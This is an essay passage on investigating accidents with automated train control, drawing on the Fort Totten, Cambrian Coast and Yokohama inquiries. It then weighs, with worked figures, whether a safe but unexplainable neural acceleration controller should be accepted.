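Past accidents are a good guide to what investigators will ask about a learned controller. The following three cases involved conventional equipment, and engineers could in principle follow how each part worked. Investigators still needed recordings and tests to find out how the parts had affected one another.

### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a metro train in Washington, D.C., ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train, who was in the cab while the automatic train operation (ATO) system drove. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traced the collision to the equipment that detects trains. The ATO system had followed a wrong speed command.

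The metro divided its track into sections, each with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. In an empty section, an electrical signal travels through the rails to the receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, so a missing signal means the section is occupied. At Fort Totten, the transmitter also produced stray pulses, which reached the receiver through the equipment rack. The pulses resembled the normal signal, so the section counted as empty even when a train was standing in it.

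Technicians had replaced a part in the track section five days before the accident and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent. From then on, the system failed to detect almost every train in that section. Most trains coasted through to the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, traffic was heavy and a train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section. The speed command for the train behind it dropped to zero but returned to 55 mph (89 km/h) 39 seconds later.

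Investigators could establish this sequence because the control centre collected data from the track every second and archived every change. The leader of the repair crew said that the section had detected the first train after the repair, but the archived data showed that it had not. She also said that her crew had tested the section at three points, but the data were too erratic to confirm this.

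To understand the fault, the investigators varied the transmitter's power. The pulses hid trains at 55 per cent but not at 30 or 60 per cent, so an engineer who tested only those two settings would have missed the fault.

The metro had used this make of equipment since the 1970s, and in 2005 the system failed to detect stopped trains near Rosslyn station. The ATO was driving two following trains, whose operators saw the danger and stopped them about 15 and 6 metres short of a collision. The metro's engineers suspected a short circuit between two cables. The fault disappeared when they cut the tie that held the cables together, but they never found a definite cause. They replaced every component of the section.

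One engineer kept the old parts. When investigators tested them in 2009, they found the same kind of stray pulses as at Fort Totten. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn section had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

The repair at Rosslyn had removed the symptom there, but nobody knew to look for the pulses elsewhere. The metro might have prevented the later collision even without knowing the cause, because its engineers had developed a stricter test after Rosslyn. The NTSB concluded that this test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians it interviewed knew the procedure.

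Once investigators understood the cause, the metro could search for the same fault elsewhere. By the end of 2009, technicians had tested 1,482 sections. In 82 of them, they found pulses in both the transmitter and the receiver, and in eight the pulses were strong enough to need correction. The NTSB also sent recommendations to six other American transit systems that had the same make of equipment.

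This inquiry needed an explanation of why the detection equipment had failed and recorded data showing when and where. The ATO accelerated simply because of the speed command it had received.

### The Cambrian Coast line, 2017

On 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without data on temporary speed restrictions. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch. No accident resulted, but the limit was there to give people time to get off the crossing. A train 200 metres away reaches the crossing in 24 seconds at 30 km/h and in 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

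The Cambrian Coast line had used a pilot version of the European signalling system since 2011, which sends speed limits to trains by radio instead of using signals beside the track. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a summary by Network Rail, which runs the line's infrastructure, traces the failure to an automatic restart of a signalling computer the evening before. The computer did not load the speed restrictions, but a screen showed them as loaded.

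RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), describes how a driver noticed that his cab display did not show the speed restrictions and told the signaller. To catch the same fault on a driverless line, a separate program would have to compare the speed limits on the train with an independent list.

ATP can't catch this kind of failure, because it compares the train's speed with the limit it has received. A neural ATO would also have driven at 80 km/h, and a replay of its commands would have shown nothing wrong. Investigators need a record of what the signalling sent to each train. They also need the design documents to find out why the engineers considered the restart safe.

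One of RAIB's five recommendations covers these documents and calls for a process in which the client tells suppliers what safety justifications it expects and how they must keep the evidence traceable throughout the project. ORR closed the last two recommendations in March 2024, more than six years after the incident, according to its letter *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024).

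### Yokohama, 2019

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train left the Shin-Sugita terminus in Yokohama in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop at 25 km/h. The collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously. The line had run without drivers since 1994, and this type of train had been in service since 2011.

The day after the accident, the operating company said that data transmission had been normal and that the train had confirmed its change of direction (The Japan Times, 2019). The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) explains how the train could confirm one direction and travel in the other.

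One wire carried the outbound command to the motor control unit, and another carried the inbound command. The outbound wire had rubbed against a steel edge until it broke. If neither wire was live, the control unit kept the last direction in its memory.

| Trip | Direction ordered | Live wire | Direction of the motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15, after the wire broke | Outbound | None | Outbound, from memory |
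| 19:43 | Inbound | Inbound | Inbound |
| 20:15 | Outbound | None | Inbound, from memory |

The train's confirmation came from other wires, which select the cab at the front. The function that should have detected reversing also needed a live direction wire, and without one it did not apply the brakes.

The train had an event recorder, which stores data such as speed, motor current and brake pressure. It contained no sign of a wrong direction setting before the 20:15 departure. However, it had recorded the outbound wire going dead on the 19:15 trip, so investigators knew when the fault began. They then cut the same wire on another train, and when they ordered that train to run outbound, it ran inbound.

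The Japanese investigators graded how sure they were of each conclusion. They were certain that the train had started in the wrong direction, and considered it highly probable that the broken wire and the memory had caused this. They considered it only probable that the wire had been touching the steel edge since the train was new.

In this inquiry, investigators came closest to needing the reason behind a single output, because they had to find out why the motors drove inbound. They found the rule about the memory in the control unit's specification. The train's manufacturer said it received that specification only in the final stage of design. The companies involved held 63 design meetings without noticing the danger. The memory had caused no such problem in ordinary trains, where the motors generally receive no traction command unless a direction wire is live.

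A readable rule therefore helped after the accident but had not prevented it. Testing the finished train might have prevented it, and would have meant trying only eight combinations, since each of the two wires could be live or dead and the remembered direction could be either of two.

The operating company changed the software so that the motors drive only when exactly one direction wire is live. The emergency brake now stops a train that moves when both direction wires are dead. The confirmation now comes from the wires that control the motors. The Japan Transport Safety Board also recommended that the companies behind a driverless train agree on who is responsible for the whole system before they design it.

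### The same inquiry for a learned policy

Suppose a train with the neural ATO hits the buffer stop at a terminus at 3 metres per second (11 km/h), and several standing passengers fall. The ATP applied the emergency brake, but too late. The figures below are invented, except the stopping distances, which are calculated from the earlier formula.

Investigators copy the recorder's memory before anyone restarts the train's computers, because a restart may overwrite data. They also calculate a checksum, a short code that reveals any later change to the copy. The recorder's clock needs to agree with those in the ATP and the signalling. In Yokohama, investigators had to adjust the on-board times to match the ground system. If the ATO gives five commands a second, a one-second clock error would lead investigators to match each command with the wrong inputs.

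Investigators need to restore the exact software version the train was using. They can do this only if the train recorded which weights it was using, for example by storing their checksum at every start, and the supplier kept those weights, the program that runs them and the settings of the jerk limiter. Investigators should also use the same type of processor, because another type may round numbers differently.

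**Investigators can replay the inputs.** They need the network's inputs and command for every cycle and, if it has a memory, the numbers stored there. EPSF asks for this reproducibility. According to the recorder, the train was 320 metres from the buffer stop, running late and travelling at 20 metres per second. The network commanded 0.60, or 60 per cent of full traction. If the replay also gives 0.60, the right network was running and calculated correctly. If it gives a different command, investigators have to look for a wrong version, a missing input or a faulty computer.

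**Investigators can vary one input at a time.** Suppose the replay gives 0.60, but a separate radar recorded a speed of 22 metres per second, and the wheel sensor that supplied both the ATO and the ATP had read too low. When investigators change the speed to 22 and leave the other inputs unchanged, the network commands braking at 0.35. This result comes from the network itself, so they don't need a fitted explanation that might misrepresent it.

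They also need to know whether the train would still have hit the buffer stop. The brakes took 1.5 seconds to act and then slowed the train at 0.9 metres per second squared. At a true speed of 22 metres per second and with 60 per cent traction during the delay, the train needed 325 metres to stop, 5 metres more than the ATP had allowed.

| What investigators change | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The train hits the buffer stop |
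| The network coasts instead of accelerating | The train stops 18 metres short |
| The ATP has the correct speed | The train stops 54 metres short |

Either change would have prevented the collision, so the network's command was one of its causes. But the ATP is supposed to stop the train in time even under full traction. If the railway only replaced the network with a feedback controller, and that controller accelerated at the same point, the train would still hit the buffer stop. The railway therefore has to correct the speed measurement, whatever it decides about the network.

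Investigators search the whole fleet's recordings for similar failures, including other times when the wheel sensor and the radar disagreed and places where the network accelerated towards the end of its authority. At 0.6 megabytes an hour, a train that runs 6,000 hours a year produces 3.6 gigabytes of ATO data annually, and a fleet of 1,000 trains produces 3.6 terabytes. A railway can easily keep this data for many years and should do so, as the Washington archive shows.

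**Decide where the fault lay.** The evidence points to different parts of the system depending on what the earlier steps found.

| Location of the fault | Typical evidence | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The inputs were correct, but the command broke a requirement | Inputs, commands and software version |
| Sensors | An input contradicts an independent measurement | A second measurement, and maintenance records |
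| ATP | Its inputs were correct, but it intervened too late | Its inputs, calculated limits and brake commands |
| Approval | The parts worked as specified, but the combination was dangerous | The safety case, its conditions and the test results |

In the example, the sensor failed. The approval was also flawed if the assessor accepted a design in which one sensor could give false readings to both the ATO and the ATP.

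The inquiry is harder if every input was correct and the network gave a bad command. Suppose the network accelerates any train that is more than 20 seconds late and between 300 and 400 metres from a buffer stop. Engineers can find the limits of this behaviour by trying many inputs. They may then find from the training records that the simulator never included a late train at a terminus, which suggests a cause. To test this explanation, they can train a second network with such trains included and check whether the behaviour disappears.

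Investigators should also ask where else the same cause would lead to bad commands. If the simulator left out late trains at termini, it may also have left out late trains approaching a closed section of track. Retraining the network only until it brakes correctly in the replay would repeat the mistake engineers made at Rosslyn, where they made the fault disappear without learning where else to look for it.

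This step requires records that a recorder on the train can't supply. They date from long before the accident and include the simulated situations, the reward and the settings of the training program.

### Whether the other trains may keep running

A railway has to decide what to do with its other trains long before investigators finish. The final report on the Fort Totten collision in Washington took 13 months, and the one on Yokohama took 20. METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases 4th update on D.C. train crash* (2009) reported that more than five weeks after the Fort Totten collision, investigators still had work to do to understand why the train control had failed.

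Washington's metro switched to manual driving after the collision. This was a reasonable precaution while the cause was unknown, but it did not repair the train detection system, which could still send false speed commands to manually driven trains. Manual driving helped only if operators saw the danger and braked in time. The two operators near Rosslyn had done this while their trains were under automatic train operation (ATO). At Fort Totten, investigators found the emergency brake button pressed, but the train had not stopped in time.

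The NTSB published the cause in July 2010. Apart from a limited return to automatic driving on the Red Line from 2015, operators continued to drive manually until December 2024, when that line resumed automatic driving. The other lines followed in 2025. A missing explanation therefore did not cause most of the delay. Because the ATO had not caused the collision, no repair to it could show when it was safe to use again. A railway that suspends automatic driving should state at once what evidence would end the suspension.

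The line in Yokohama returned to automatic driving much sooner. Officials attended tests of manual running two days after the accident and tests of automatic running in late August 2019, well over a year before the final report. By the August tests, investigators had found the broken wire and the company had made its changes.

The Japanese transport ministry let six other driverless railways keep running, but told them to take particular care where trains reverse. It later emerged that all six compared several sources of information about a train's direction and kept the train still if the sources did not match. The decision turned out well, but the ministry could have had better grounds for it from the start by quickly comparing the designs.

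After an accident involving a learned policy, investigators need to know whether anything changed shortly beforehand. The fleet of 1,000 trains runs about 115,000 hours a week. If its first dangerous failure comes after 30 million hours with the same software and equipment, the chance of another within a week is roughly 0.4 per cent. If the failure comes five days after an update that may have caused it, the relevant record is only 82,000 hours long, and the same method gives a chance of about 75 per cent. One failure is too little evidence for a precise figure, but the difference is large enough to justify going back to the old version immediately.

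If the fault lies in the policy, withdrawing only the train that had the accident achieves little, because the others use the same weights. The railway can instead stop using the policy in the conditions where the fault appears, for example by having staff drive late trains into termini. It can do this only if engineers can reproduce the command in a replay and have found which conditions trigger the fault. Otherwise, it doesn't know which conditions to avoid, and the case for suspending the policy on the whole fleet is much stronger.

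Suspending the policy would be the wrong response to the faulty wheel sensor, because the ATP would still receive the wrong speed. Until engineers have checked every sensor, the railway could make the ATP add 10 per cent to the measured speed. At a reading of 20 metres per second, the ATP would then allow 379 metres for braking instead of 320, and the train in the example would have stopped in time.

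## Should a safe but unexplained controller be accepted?

After an accident, a railway has an obvious reason to find out what its controller did. The ethical question is harder when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the neural acceleration policy runs under ATP, has a good record within its scope of use and comes with strong design evidence. The only remaining complaint is that nobody can give the reasons for its commands. The argument for accepting it has three premises:

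1. A railway owes the people it exposes to a risk only that the risk be low.
2. Engineers can show that the risk is low without explaining the controller.
3. Demanding an explanation would make the train no safer, or would make it less safe.

If all three are true, a regulator who insists on an explanation does nothing for passengers and may put them in more danger.

Philosophers have mostly debated this argument with medicine, loans and courts in mind. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes two camps. One, which includes Alex London and Maya Krishnan, judges an AI system by the results it leads to. The other also cares about how people are treated in the process.

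### What a railway owes the people it puts at risk

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that good results are not enough. She bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to put their interests to decision-makers, plan ahead under the rules and get mistakes corrected. Opaque decisions threaten this, and she is most concerned about hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to deal with.

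A typical case is a bank that uses AI to refuse someone credit. If the applicant learns why, she can send proof that she has already repaid a debt the bank counted, or pay off some of her debts before she applies again if they are too high.

A passenger who learns why the network commanded 0.27 at 600 metres can't do anything comparable. The network had no information about her, so she has nothing to correct, and she can't behave differently tomorrow to get a command of 0.30. Everyone on the train gets the same acceleration. Vredenburgh's argument therefore gives hardly any support to a duty to explain individual traction commands, although a railway may resemble the institutions she has in mind, since some commuters have no other way to get to work.

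It gives more support to a duty to explain the reward. Engineers decide how many points to deduct for a jolt and how many for a late arrival. If they put punctuality first, frail passengers who have to stand endure more jolts so that everyone else arrives earlier. A passengers' group can object to this choice and propose another, but only if the railway publishes it, which does not require analysing the controller's weights.

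A passenger who falls and breaks a wrist has a stronger claim to an explanation. Self-advocacy includes holding people to account for mistakes, and to do that she may need to know whether the jerk limiter failed and who approved it. This explanation is about what caused her fall, so it should include the network's command only if the command contributed.

Other philosophers doubt that the right exists even for loans. *No right to an explanation* argues that the right doesn't exist in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract. A railway doesn't have to take sides in this dispute, because Vredenburgh's reasons for the right don't apply to the 0.27.

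A controller with a low total risk can still be unfair. Suppose a learned detector halves the number of people hit by trains, but misses wheelchair users at level crossings more often than drivers did. Wheelchair users then have a legitimate complaint, although the railway as a whole is safer. According to Buijsman, Krishnan argues that people can find such a bias in the pattern of outcomes without explaining the system. Engineers could stage tests with wheelchairs and compare the miss rates. However, such tests can only find bias against groups that somebody thinks of testing, and an explanation might reveal bias against a group that nobody had considered.

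The premise is therefore too narrow, because a railway also owes people a fair distribution of the risk and an answer if it injures them. But it can provide both without giving a reason for every command.

### Attaching the demand to the decision

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to any general rule that AI must be explicable. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes the decision. He demands an explanation if his daughter hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why.

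One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, because the operator is still listening. Robbins accepts this software without an explanation, though he notes a concern that operators may come to rely on it.

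The acceleration policy is in a similar position, because the ATP and the jerk limiter work regardless of what the network does. Most of the policy's decisions are between safe ways to cover the distance, so by Robbins's test they need no explanation. But a detector on a driverless train can kill someone if it wrongly reports a clear track, and no person is watching the track. Robbins holds that machine learning should not make decisions that need an explanation, so his rule seems to forbid the detector.

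In another example, Robbins accepts unexplained software that judges whether a mole is cancerous, because it outperforms dermatologists, who also find it difficult to say what a malignant mole looks like. Train drivers would find it just as difficult to say how they recognise a child. Robbins considers the mole software harmless because a positive result only leads to a biopsy, but this overlooks patients whose cancer it misses. If better performance justifies using the software despite that danger, it would also justify using a detector that demonstrably outperformed drivers.

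### Evidence without an explanation

According to Buijsman, Krishnan argues that people can be justified in relying on a process they don't understand if it is reliable enough. Commuters rely on a station clock in this way. But somebody has to establish that the process is reliable, and checking a clock is much easier than checking that a train has fewer than one serious accident in 10⁸ hours.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept unexplained systems when errors have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated solutions so thoroughly that they trust the system even though it isn't perfect. One of their examples is aircraft collision avoidance, where errors obviously matter, so the case for accepting it has to rest on study and validation.

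*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites examples of that work, including estimates of collision risk, stress tests and formal verification, some of it for neural networks. These methods go well beyond counting flights without a collision. Engineers can describe the danger in a few quantities, such as the distance between two aircraft and how quickly it is shrinking. They understand the problem very well, even where they can't give a reason for each output.

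Doshi-Velez and Kim also count safety among the reasons people need explanations, because nobody can test a complex system completely or list every way it might fail. Their distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness makes the two positions compatible. Engineers can quantify uncertainty. If rails are slippery on 3 per cent of days, nobody knows whether tomorrow will be one of them, but the safety case can allow for the risk. Incompleteness means that something is missing from the description of the problem. If nobody thought to include late trains at a terminus in the simulator, no probability in the safety case covers them.

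Under ATP, engineers have an almost complete description of how bad driving could cause a collision. Stopping distance depends on speed, gradient, delay, maximum acceleration and braking rate, and engineers can measure each one or set a limit for it. The premise that evidence can replace explanation is therefore well supported for the acceleration policy, but much less so for an obstacle detector, because nobody can list everything a person on the track might look like.

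Some philosophers who put reliability first ask for more than test results. Buijsman describes the position of Durán and Jongsma, who look for signs of reliability in formal methods, measured performance and expert knowledge. Software that predicts criminality from photographs of faces might do well in a technical test but would still fail their standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of criminality.

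An assessor could use the same reasoning to reject the detector that recognises people only by their orange vests, but she would first have to find out what it responds to. The evidence that a detector is reliable therefore already includes a kind of explanation.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. According to Buijsman's summary, London argues that because doctors often lack a theory of why a treatment works, it makes no sense to hold AI to a higher standard. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed.

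Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease predicted that this would make the cancer return less often. Clinical trials eventually proved the theory wrong.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one, and that a system can't save patients if doctors ignore it. This argument doesn't apply to a driverless train, which carries out the controller's commands regardless of what anyone thinks of the controller.

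The comparison with medicines shows that people can have good evidence that something works before they know why. But it is less helpful for trains, because the evidence for a medicine can draw on hundreds of deaths. Suppose a trial gives 5,000 patients a new medicine and another 5,000 the usual one, and 400 die with the new medicine and 500 with the usual one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 trials. The researchers can be this confident because they have counted 900 deaths. A railway can't wait for 900 serious accidents, or even nine, before deciding whether a controller is safe.

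A medicine also keeps the same composition for years, while a supplier may retrain a neural network every six months. Most patients agree to their treatment and can stop it, but a motorist whose car has stalled on a level crossing has no such choice about the train's controller.

London objects to putting explanation first in fields, such as medicine, where people know little about the underlying causes. His argument gives only weak support to an opaque acceleration policy, because engineers designed the train, can calculate its motion from its mass, motors and brakes, and can build a readable controller to drive it. The argument fits obstacle detection better, since nobody can write down how to recognise a person, but railways have no test of obstacle detection as informative as a clinical trial.

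Blackman's review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all unexplained medical AI. A driverless train has no one in the doctor's role to reject a bad command. The ATP partly fills that role for the acceleration policy, but a detector working alone has no such check.

### Drivers whose minds nobody can inspect

Critics of AI in science point out that nobody can guarantee that a network used only relevant features to classify something. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that nobody can guarantee this for a human scientist either, because irrelevant features can influence her without her noticing. Her colleagues can still have good reasons to trust her classifications. Railways likewise trust drivers without being able to check everything that influences their decisions.

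But an examiner who passes a human driver relies on what he knows about how people see, as well as on the test. If the candidate recognises a man in a blue coat, the examiner can assume she will also recognise one in a grey coat. He can't assume this of a network that passes the same test. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway, an error that no examiner would think of testing for in a human driver.

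Drivers also differ from one another, whereas every train in a fleet may run the same network. If each of 1,000 drivers has a 1 per cent chance of having a dangerous habit, about ten will have one. If 1,000 trains share a network with a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault, there is a 99 per cent chance that no train has the fault and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The average is ten in both cases, but the bad outcome is far worse when the trains share a network.

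A driver also has personal reasons to be careful, because she could lose her job or be hurt in a crash. Neither risk applies to the network, so people at the railway and the supplier have to answer for what it does.

In other respects the machine is easier to trust. Engineers can put it through a million simulated runs before it carries anyone, and they can replay the exact moment of an error. The comparison with drivers is a good argument against requiring a reason for every action a train takes, but it doesn't support the idea that a driving test would be enough for the machine.

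### Whether an explanation makes the train safer

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models do not have to perform worse than unreadable ones, especially on data made up of meaningful quantities. Many people assume that they do, and so that requiring an explanation reduces safety. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program that takes more than 130 factors into account, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted this about as accurately.

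Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. The choice of algorithm changed the results by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, which helped them find errors in the data and correct false assumptions.

The acceleration policy has five meaningful inputs, and Rudin expects readable models to do well on this kind of problem. Her evidence comes from prediction, not from driving vehicles, so a railway would have to test this. The Sophia University controller described earlier outperformed four other learning algorithms in simulation, but a railway can't infer from that result how much it would lose by choosing a well-tuned readable controller.

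Some of Rudin's methods put an explicit price on complexity. The training algorithm looks for the model that minimises

share of errors + λ × number of conditions

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a condition only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Engineers could design a driving rule in the same way, with wasted energy in place of errors. If each condition had to save at least 0.5 per cent of the energy used, they would keep "coast earlier before a downhill slope" if it saved 0.8 per cent, but not if it saved 0.2 per cent.

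Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. For an ATO, this would take little work and be informative. Suppose the best readable controller triggers the ATP as rarely as the network but uses 2 per cent more energy. The railway then knows that the network saves electricity but adds no safety, and can decide whether the saving is worth the loss of readability. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she thinks some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

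She is much more sceptical of adding explanations to an existing black box. If an explanation matched the network perfectly, the railway could use it to drive the train without the network. If the explanation is wrong one time in ten, nobody can tell when it is wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximations can help people understand how a system behaves and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That may be true for a remote operator who has time to look at a detector's report, but it is irrelevant to an acceleration policy that gives five commands a second with nobody checking them.

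Robbins has a different reason for thinking that explanations add little. Robbins argues that people can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. For example, they must know that a bank may consider an applicant's debts but not her height. If they know this, Robbins says, they can write those rules into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

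But people can know what matters without knowing how to weigh it. An engineer may not know how much earlier a late train should coast on a 1 per cent slope, though she knows that the train's serial number should make no difference. The gap is wider in obstacle detection. Everyone knows that an orange vest doesn't make something a person, but nobody can write a conventional program that reliably recognises people. An explanation can therefore expose a bad reason even in a system that nobody could have written by hand.

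Explanations might also help the people who supervise a system, although the evidence is mixed. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with help from an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time. This was because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another study, recruiters put in less effort and did worse with a system that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate. A very good detector might similarly make a remote operator less attentive.

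Krishnan suggests that someone who disagrees with a system only needs to know which features it considered. Buijsman doubts this, because in most studies such information helped people little or not at all. Explanations that researchers had tailored to the task did help in a few studies. A railway that wants explanations to improve supervision therefore has to test them with its own operators.

### Two controllers compared

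An explanation may leave today's risk unchanged but help engineers reduce it later. Buijsman argues that explanations can help engineers correct mistakes, but concedes that engineers have few ways to change a network's behaviour other than retraining it. If an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, he sees no objection to it based on outcomes. Invented figures show when an opaque system would lead to better results.

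Suppose a railway runs 1,000 trains for 6,000 hours a year each over thirty years, a total of 1.8 × 10⁸ train hours. Controller A, which engineers can explain, has 4 × 10⁻⁸ serious accidents per train hour, while controller B, which nobody can explain, has 2 × 10⁻⁸. If neither controller improves, the railway can expect 7.2 serious accidents with A and 3.6 with B.

A's first accident comes after 2.5 × 10⁷ hours on average, or just over four years. Suppose the explanation of that accident leads to a repair that halves A's rate for the remaining 1.55 × 10⁸ hours. The expected total is then

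1 + (1.55 × 10⁸) × (2 × 10⁻⁸) = 4.1

If the repair cuts the rate to a quarter, the total is about 2.6.

| Controller | Accidents expected in thirty years |
|---|---|
| A, without improvement | 7.2 |
| A, rate halved after the first accident | 4.1 |
| A, rate cut to a quarter after the first accident | 2.6 |
| B, without improvement | 3.6 |
| B, rate halved after the first accident | 2.3 |

The repair has to remove at least 58 per cent of A's risk for A to do better than an unimproved B. Halving A's rate only brings it level with B's, so A never makes up for its worse start. Even if the repair cuts the rate to a quarter, A needs twelve and a half years to catch up, so a railway that plans to replace the system after ten years should still prefer B.

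How much one repair helps depends on what causes A's accidents. If A has ten equally dangerous faults and engineers remove one, the total falls only from 7.2 accidents to 6.6, however good the explanation was. If a single fault causes three quarters of the accidents, removing it cuts the accident rate by three quarters, but there is a one in four chance that the first accident had a different cause. Engineers may also learn from later accidents. If they halved the rate after each one, A would have roughly three accidents in thirty years, slightly fewer than B would have without any improvements.

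B may improve as well, because engineers can replay its accident and then retrain the network or restrict its use. B's first accident comes after 5 × 10⁷ hours on average. If these changes halve its accident rate from then on, its total falls to 2.3, which is lower than A's total with A's rate cut to a quarter. But retraining could also introduce a new fault and make B worse. The choice therefore depends on how much better engineers can repair A than B, and on how long the trains will run. Being able to explain A is useful here only if it leads to better repairs.

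Keeping B out of service also carries a risk. If a regulator waits five years in the hope of an explanation, the fleet runs 30 million hours with A instead and has, on average, 0.6 more serious accidents than it would with B.

### Telling the two controllers apart

The comparison assumes both rates are known, but a railway would find it very hard to learn them from accidents. Even if one fleet ran with A and an identical fleet ran with B for the full thirty years, and neither controller changed, there would be a 17 per cent chance that B had at least as many accidents as A. If both fleets started on the same day, there would be a one in three chance that the first serious accident involved B. The railway might then abandon the safer controller, especially if nobody could explain what it did.

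Even a typical result, such as seven accidents for A and four for B, would be weak evidence that A is more dangerous. If the two were equally safe, A would still have at least seven of the eleven accidents 27 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that A is more dangerous, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the railway would need about 55 accidents in total, which would mean running each fleet for around 150 years.

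The ATP intervenes much more often. If A triggers the ATP once in 1,000 hours and B once in 2,000, the two fleets will produce 55 interventions in two to three days. These interventions are good evidence about which controller drives closer to its limits, but B might trigger the ATP less often and still cause worse situations when it does.

In practice, then, the estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for B would come largely from design evidence, and it might be an average of very different possible rates. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B's rate is 10⁻⁸ and a 10 per cent chance that an undiscovered fault raises it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The average is still 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the expected number of accidents still 3.6. But if the fault exists, the railway would have about twenty accidents in thirty years, nearly three times as many as with an unimproved A.

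The railway can limit this danger by deciding in advance when to withdraw B. Suppose it will go back to A if B has two serious accidents within its first three years. It would then have about a 59 per cent chance of withdrawing a bad B and about a 1.4 per cent chance of withdrawing a good one. This rule works without an explanation of B's decisions, but only if the railway keeps A ready for use.
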